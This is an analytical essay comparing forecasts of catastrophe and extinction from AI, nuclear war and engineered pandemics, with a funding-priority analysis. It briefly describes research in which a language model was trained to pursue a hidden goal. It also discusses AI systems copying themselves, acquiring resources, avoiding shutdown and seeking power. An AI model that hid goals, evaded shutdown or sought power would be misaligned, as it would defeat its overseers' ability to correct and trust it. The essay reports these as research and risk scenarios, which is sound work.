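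An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but that is weak evidence that AI can forecast as far ahead as 2100. The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their training data includes decades of human argument about AI risk, so their estimates aren't independent evidence when they match those of worried humans.

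When told to assume faster progress than they expected over the next six months, the models raised their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Their conditional estimates are probably even less reliable than their ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

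### Which catastrophes would leave no survivors

Side by side, the main estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Who answered | Threshold | By | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | Conference participants | 1 billion deaths | 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Oxford, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
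| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Under 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 12% | – | – | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Under 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | – | – | – |
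| Panel, 2026 | Experts | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 5% | – | – | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | Four models | At least 10% of people die | 2100 | 12.3% | – | – | 19% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Shulman had told Dai that the catastrophic and existential risks from AI were close to each other, while biology had a large gap between them. A simple division gives a rough test of this:

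share of catastrophes that end in extinction = chance of extinction ÷ chance of catastrophe

The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% and the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, so extinction makes up about 18% of their catastrophe risk for AI. That share is about 2% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens. Based on the AI experts' answers, it is 25% for AI.

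These figures support Shulman's contrast between AI and biology. Both groups gave an AI catastrophe a far higher chance of killing everyone than the superforecasters gave a pandemic. But "close" is too strong, since even the AI experts' figures imply that three out of four AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. Shulman was talking about existential risk, though, and the tournament's extinction figures exclude permanent AI takeovers with survivors and nuclear wars from which civilisation never recovers.

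The share of AI catastrophes that superforecasters expect to end in extinction rises from 1% for those before 2030 to 4% for those before 2050 and 18% for those before 2100. This would make sense if an early AI might cause terrible damage by accident or by helping an attacker, while a later one might be able to hunt for survivors.

All these shares are rough, because each divides one median by another, and the median person for extinction may not be the median person for catastrophe. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.1%. Dividing the median for extinction, 0.1%, by the median for catastrophe, 2%, gives 5%. But the forecasters' own shares are 90%, 1% and 1%, so the median share is 1%. This effect is probably too small to explain the difference between 18% and 1%, but it could easily explain the difference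 between nuclear weapons and pathogens.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

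The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

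On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

The superforecasters did better on some other subjects, including green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. A simple rule that extended current trends beat most individual forecasters in both groups. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a reason to use medians for long-range questions too.

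The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions about 2025 and how worried they were about extinction by 2100. It had hoped that accuracy would show whom to trust about extinction.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. This narrowed the gap between the two groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement was about what AGI would do.

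If recent progress convinced the superforecasters that AGI was coming, their own answers suggest they would raise their estimate to about 1%, still well below the experts' estimate. They might go higher if they expected AGI by 2030 instead of 2070, since people would have less time to prepare. In 2022, they gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom, the tournament's chosen judge, would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%.

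### Who counts as an expert

The tournament's experts may have worried more about extinction than other people in their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organisations working on existential risk and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. When asked about this, Williams agreed that they were probably more concerned about extinction than people at an ordinary health security conference would be.

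Some participants also doubted the experts' knowledge of AI. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, who had disputed Freitas's grey goo calculations in 2000 and entered the tournament as a superforecaster. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also felt that spreading the discussion over 59 questions had left too little time for the important disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would become superhuman.

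The 2026 panel suggests how much the choice of experts affects the estimates. Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, while the tournament's AI experts had put it at 12% four years earlier. AI became far more capable in between, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The panel was also ten times as large as the tournament's group of about 30 AI experts. The estimate probably fell more because the experts were chosen more broadly than because of good news about AI, which is a reason to give the 12% less weight.

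But a broader group isn't necessarily better. Someone who builds image classifiers may know a lot about AI but have spent little time thinking about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Nobody has found a group that knows the arguments well and wasn't selected for believing them.

Before he read the results, Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. He was uncomfortable disagreeing with so many experts and good forecasters, but McCluskey's account made their arguments sound like ones he had already heard and rejected. He still lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

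### Anchors and very small numbers

The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. One critic suspected that the AI experts had stayed close to 5% just because they saw it first, an effect called anchoring, and that superforecasters were better at ignoring it. That would explain some of the gap between the two groups, but so would the experts having read the arguments behind the earlier estimates and agreed with them.

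The public's answers seem to depend on how researchers ask. People gave different estimates of the chance of extinction when the question included examples of other unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage.

Karger admitted that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Rounding 4.2% to 4% hardly changes an estimate, but someone who believes that extinction has a 0.05% chance and writes 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, has made it twenty times larger. Errors like this would make extinction look too likely compared with catastrophes that leave survivors. They would also inflate the smallest risks most, so a survey that allows only whole percentages could make pandemics look nearly as likely as AI to end humanity.

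### What the disagreement is about

People can reach very different totals by disagreeing a little at each step. Hadshar includes an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who divided the danger from AI before 2070 into stages. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world, and an 80% chance that they will then have strong reasons to use it. He gave a 40% chance that making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that look useful, and a 65% chance that some of them will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion:

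0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14, or 14%

Carlsmith thought some of those disasters would be limited, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. Someone who halved each of his four probabilities would put the chance of such a disaster at 0.8% instead of 14%, without considering any step impossible. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore argue for a long time without finding a single claim that explains their disagreement.

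The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly moved closer together.

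They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best question they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. One possible event that mattered to both groups was an independent organisation such as METR concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would then raise their estimate roughly tenfold, to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of that happening.

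The two groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Their risk estimates for this century differed by more than a hundredfold, but their estimates for the next thousand years were close. Over that longer period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a disaster that at least halved the population and left people much worse off, and the worried group gave 40%.

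So the sceptics mostly expected the danger to come later. Their 0.12% offers little reassurance to someone who cares about humanity's long-term future, although that person could reasonably deal with nuclear war and pandemics first if AI won't be dangerous for centuries. The sceptics' 30% also covers a period over which no one has a forecasting track record.

### Whether to use the numbers

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, argues that governments shouldn't rely on forecasts of extinction from AI. People tend to trust a number more than a vague worry because most probabilities that policymakers see come from a tested method, but a number for AI extinction may be only a guess. The authors say that any sensible official would ask for evidence if they claimed an 80% chance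 of aliens landing within ten years, and that governments owe the public an explanation before restricting what people may do. One of the authors advises the institute's expert panel and thinks its forecasts about AI are extremely valuable, but he objects to forecasts of existential risk from AI.

Historical data helps forecasters but doesn't remove the need for judgement. Natural plagues have killed more than 1% of humanity often enough that history alone suggests a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. Working from the same records, the tournament's experts estimated 8% and its superforecasters 4%, both below the historical rate because medicine has improved. The forecasters had no comparable disaster to start from for AI, and the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters'.

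The essay is right that 0.38% and 3% look more precise than they are. But an official who ignores both numbers still has to decide whether to spend more on AI risk than on pandemic risk, and so has to guess which is more dangerous. Karger defends forecasting on the grounds that people who debate these policies already make such guesses without stating them, and that others can at least dispute a published estimate. The superforecasters put AI first for most of the hypothetical budgets the institute gave them, even though they thought it very unlikely to cause extinction this century.

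## Where additional money and work would do most good

After months of debate, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. These answers are compatible because a large risk may already have so much funding that a little more makes little difference.

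### What an extra dollar is worth

To compare risks by scale, neglectedness and tractability, people commonly assume that each doubling of effort removes the same share of a risk. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to:

risk × tractability ÷ current spending

Here, tractability is the share of a risk that doubling the spending on it would remove. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and removes the same share of a smaller remaining risk, so a very large donor should spread money across the risks until an extra dollar does the same amount of good in each.

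Real work is lumpier than this. Twice as many respirators protect about twice as many people, but half a treaty may be worth nothing.

### How much easier the rivals would have to be

Nobody has measured tractability for these risks, but the formula can still show how much easier work on pandemics or nuclear war would have to be to match work on AI. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. To make up for that difference, tractability divided by current spending would have to be 38 times as high for pathogens as for AI. This would be the case if, for example, doubling spending removed twice as large a share of the risk and current spending was a nineteenth as large. For nuclear weapons, the ratio would have to be about 5 times as high as for AI.

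If the goal is to prevent any disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures fall to 2.7 and 0.5. Nuclear work would then match AI work even if it were only half as tractable per dollar already spent.

Other people's estimates give different break-even figures:

| Whose estimates | What counts | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 38 | 5 |
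| Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Experts on each risk | Extinction | 3 | – |
| Experts on each risk | Over 10% of people die | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 3 | 100 |

The nuclear experts' 8% chance of a catastrophe, in the fourth row, comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

By the superforecasters' estimates, the ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk is 14 times smaller for catastrophe than for extinction, and the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is nearly 10 times smaller. After months of debate, superforecasters and AI experts differ on AI risk by less than that, by a factor of about 8 for extinction and 6 for catastrophe. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should therefore probably decide whether they care more about preventing extinction or catastrophe before arguing further about AI.

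Extinction from engineered pathogens is an exception. The seven biology experts put the risk at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, so their break-even is only 3. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives a reason to doubt that 1%, which is that the median expert also expected no biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The experts may have thought most of the danger would come later, or had in mind something the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also not have checked that their answers were consistent.

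The superforecasters' 0.01% is also uncertain. Their estimate was about ten times higher in the survey before the tournament, which would put the break-even nearer 4 than 38. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on short-term questions, so that accuracy doesn't help to choose between them.

Ord's figure of 100 for nuclear weapons leaves out war's indirect effects. The break-even falls to about 6 if the calculation uses the 1.7 percentage points he attributes to great-power war as a whole.

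The best use of money also depends on when each risk is likely to arise. For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, and ten times as likely to cause extinction. For the period up to 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. If these estimates are right, a project that helps only for the next few years, such as repairing a hotline between two governments, should address nuclear war, while research that takes decades to produce results could address AI. But the same forecasters expected AI to advance much more slowly than it has.

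### Whether AI is still neglected

Shulman's 2012 case for prioritizing AI risk relied on how little anyone was spending on it. In 2010, the Singularity Institute ran on about $500,000.

Funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then. The largest known private funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to an analysis on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, the foundation said it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. That is about 700 times the institute's 2010 budget. The foundation's public database lists another $240.6 million from its AI fund so far in 2026. Adding a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which the database omits, brings the year's total to about $400 million.

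Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) puts the foundation's AI safety spending in 2023 at $46 million. If that figure covers the same kinds of work as the 2025 figure, spending rose seven- to eightfold in two years. By the formula, an extra dollar in 2025 did about 13% as much good as in 2023, unless the risk or the tractability of the work had risen. Both may well have risen, but it would be hard to show that together they rose eightfold.

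The number of people has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time staff do technical safety research and another 500 work on policy, advocacy and similar subjects, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are rough counts of people at known organisations. One researcher wrote that his centre had 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed, while another thought only about a quarter of the 25 listed for his centre should have been counted.

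A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. If those rates continued, the number of safety researchers for each person building AI would halve in about six years, even as the safety field grew quickly. However, a safety method that works doesn't need one researcher for every engineer.

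Private funding for preventing nuclear war has fallen. In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation, then the field's largest private funder, announced it would leave. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated that this would cut the total from roughly $50 million a year to about $30 million. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI in 2025. Governments spend far more. The US spends about $2.5 billion a year on nuclear non-proliferation, mostly to secure dangerous material and detect smuggling.

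The comparison with AI depends heavily on whether that money counts. Suppose nuclear and AI work are equally tractable, and use the superforecasters' risks and the $351 million for AI. An extra dollar for nuclear work then does this many times as much good as one for AI:

| Nuclear spending | Counting extinction | Counting catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Private only ($30 million) | 2.3 | 22 |
| Private and US government ($2.53 billion) | 0.03 | 0.3 |

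If only private spending is counted, nuclear work ranks above AI even for someone who cares only about extinction, but AI ranks far higher once government spending on nuclear work is included. The second row is somewhat unfair to nuclear work because it omits government and company spending on AI safety. A figure close to the first row is more relevant to a donor who funds independent policy research, which government programmes mostly don't replace.

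Spending on biological risk is even harder to count. Before COVID-19, researchers at Johns Hopkins put American federal spending on health security at more than $10 billion a year, about 28 times Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025. Most of it went to programmes that also deal with ordinary disease and other emergencies. If only 1% helped against engineered pandemics, the relevant total would be $100 million, less than AI gets. Biological work would then need to be only about three-quarters as tractable as AI work for additional money to do as much good, given the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe.

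Work on AI risk therefore still looks neglected compared with public health as a whole and with spending on making AI more capable, but no longer compared with private work on nuclear war. Many of the donors Shulman was writing for would face that last comparison.

Small projects can also go unfunded when total funding is large. Manifund counts 43 people working on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI teams. If they gave out $351 million in a year, each would be responsible for about $8 million. A team like that has little time for someone who needs $20,000, so a small donor who knows the field may still find very good projects.

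### Karnofsky's objections and his change of mind

All of this assumes that the work does some good, which was a serious question in 2012. One commenter under *against “AI risk”* asked whether work on AI risk would achieve much. The only historical case they knew of was the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They doubted that people with little knowledge of physics could have done anything useful about it more than ten years in advance, or that Edward Teller had needed a warning in a textbook before he checked. They thought Bill Gates would work on AI risk once it became clear what to do.

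This is a good argument for waiting if experts can settle the problem with a calculation when the time comes, but not if solving it takes decades.

In May 2012, a month after Dai's post, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence that they help people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he wrote that he found the institute's arguments unconvincing and wasn't sure its work would lower the risk at all. The institute hoped to prove that an AI's goals were safe before switching it on. Karnofsky thought an extremely powerful AI built this way would be very dangerous however careful the theory, because it would be untested and one mistake could be fatal.

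He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works out answers and shows them to people without acting on them, as Google Maps does with routes. He criticised the institute itself for having few impressive achievements or endorsements and for not finding ways to test its ideas against the outside world. He rejected the reply that even a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of lives would justify a donation.

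People had also argued about tools under Dai's post, where one commenter suggested running the same program as both an agent and a tool, then asking the tool whether the agent was trustworthy. Dai answered that a person with superintelligent tools could manipulate others just as an AI with its own goals could. He thought that anyone who could build a tool that protected people from manipulation, without preventing them from ever changing their minds, would already have pretty much solved friendly AI. Karnofsky's distinction has also lost much of its force since then, as companies turned their tools into agents because agents are more useful.

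Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of how the institute had operated. He thought the other objections were mistaken, but admitted that the institute hadn't answered them clearly in writing.

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its main priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once expected some established field to contain the relevant experts, who would have noticed a serious danger. He gave up this expectation, which is close to the astronomer test from the 2012 thread, after concluding that no such field existed.

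Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk more than about MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year, as much as MIRI's whole 2010 budget, but expressed strong doubts about its research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI. It disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them. These ties make his reversal weaker evidence than a stranger's would be, though he had been MIRI's best-known critic and had friends in the field before he agreed with it.

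His doubts about the institute's technical work have held up fairly well. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and turned mainly to communication and policy. Its mathematical theories have had little influence on how companies train AI.

The institute was much better at persuading people to care. That makes it harder to say whether the institute helped, since Altman credits Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The $30 million grant is hard to judge for the same reason. If OpenAI did more to bring superintelligence closer than to improve safety, the grant's tractability was negative, and the formula gives it a negative value however large the risk and however neglected the cause.

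### What a funder could buy

In biology, a donor with $10 million could buy 250,000 reusable respirators at the $40 assumed earlier, and anyone could check whether they fit and filter the air. The money could also pay for tests of whether DNA suppliers will ship dangerous sequences. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Repeating the test after a change in the law would show whether that number had fallen.

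Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study estimated that compulsory screening and safeguards on AI models would together remove about 89% of the risk added by an AI that let half of non-experts make a flu virus. This is the closest figure in this debate to a direct estimate of tractability. But it concerns epidemics that kill 100,000 people, and the same measures might do much less against a government or a hostile superintelligence.

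Another $10 million would raise private spending on nuclear policy by a third, but it can't buy safety directly because governments own the weapons. It could pay for researchers, unofficial meetings between rivals, and people who bring proposals to officials. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about possible policies. These included a crisis communication network, secure against cyberattack, connecting all nuclear-armed states, and a review by each of those states of its own systems for ways they could cause an accidental launch. Both policies seem cheap compared with a missile, but donors can only fund advocacy for them.

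Grants for work on nuclear risk sometimes achieve a great deal and sometimes have no visible effect. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, funded studies that helped persuade the US Congress in 1991 to pay for dismantling Soviet weapons, and the resulting programme deactivated more than 7,000 warheads. The MacArthur Foundation tried to end the production of material for bombs, but stopped funding nuclear work after an outside evaluation found no clear path from its grants to that goal. Its departure made the field more neglected, but the evaluation suggests that some of the work was less tractable than people had hoped. A year without a nuclear war is little evidence of whether grants helped, since most years would have passed without one anyway.

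In AI, $10 million might pay a few dozen researchers for a year. Unlike in 2012, they would have systems to experiment on. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or inner workings. Experiments like this provide the kind of feedback Karnofsky had asked for. They show which methods work on a model people can already control, but nobody can yet test whether those methods would work on one much smarter than the researchers.

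Biological defences are the easiest to test, and AI safety work is easier to test than it used to be. But donors can't judge how much a project will reduce the risk of extinction from how easily its results can be measured. A respirator may work perfectly and remove almost none of that risk, while an alignment idea that can't be tested might remove a lot of it or none.

Hadshar notes that an individual's choice of what to work on can depend mainly on personal fit. A virologist who would be twenty times as useful in biology as in AI should probably stay in biology. But if she cares only about extinction and accepts the superforecasters' numbers, even that advantage might not be enough to justify staying.

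### How the forecasters would divide the money

The tournament's participants had to make these decisions themselves, in surveys before and after the debates. They had to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers who could be effective in many fields. They also had to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

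Two groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, which makes twelve sets of answers. According to Hadshar, AI got the largest share in eleven of them. The exception was the $50 billion question in the final survey, where the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. In both surveys, both groups gave AI a smaller share on the $50 billion question than on the other two.

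Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the margin but should still get less than nuclear risk in total. The formula supports this reading. If there is no existing spending, neglectedness doesn't affect the split, and if all the work is equally tractable, a donor should divide the money roughly in proportion to the risks. The superforecasters' catastrophe estimates would give nuclear weapons 58%, AI 31% and engineered pathogens 12%, which puts nuclear weapons ahead of AI, as their answer did. Their extinction estimates would have given AI 82% and nuclear weapons only 16%, so they seem to have cared a good deal about disasters that leave survivors.

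How much another 100 researchers would add to a field depends on how neglected it is. About 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022, so another 100 would have increased the field by a quarter, but they would hardly have been noticeable among the world's epidemiologists.

These answers are weaker evidence than the forecasts because nobody could score them for accuracy and some of the experts came from organisations that already worked on existential risk. The superforecasters' answers are harder to dismiss, since most of them thought AI very unlikely to cause extinction and still wanted to spend more on reducing the risk. Some participants said others might not spend more because AI risk sounds strange and each company or country would rather someone else paid to reduce it.

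The answers also date from 2022, when AI safety was a much smaller field. A superforecaster who wanted to give the next $10,000 to AI safety then, because it received so little money, could give it to nuclear work today without having changed their beliefs about the risks.
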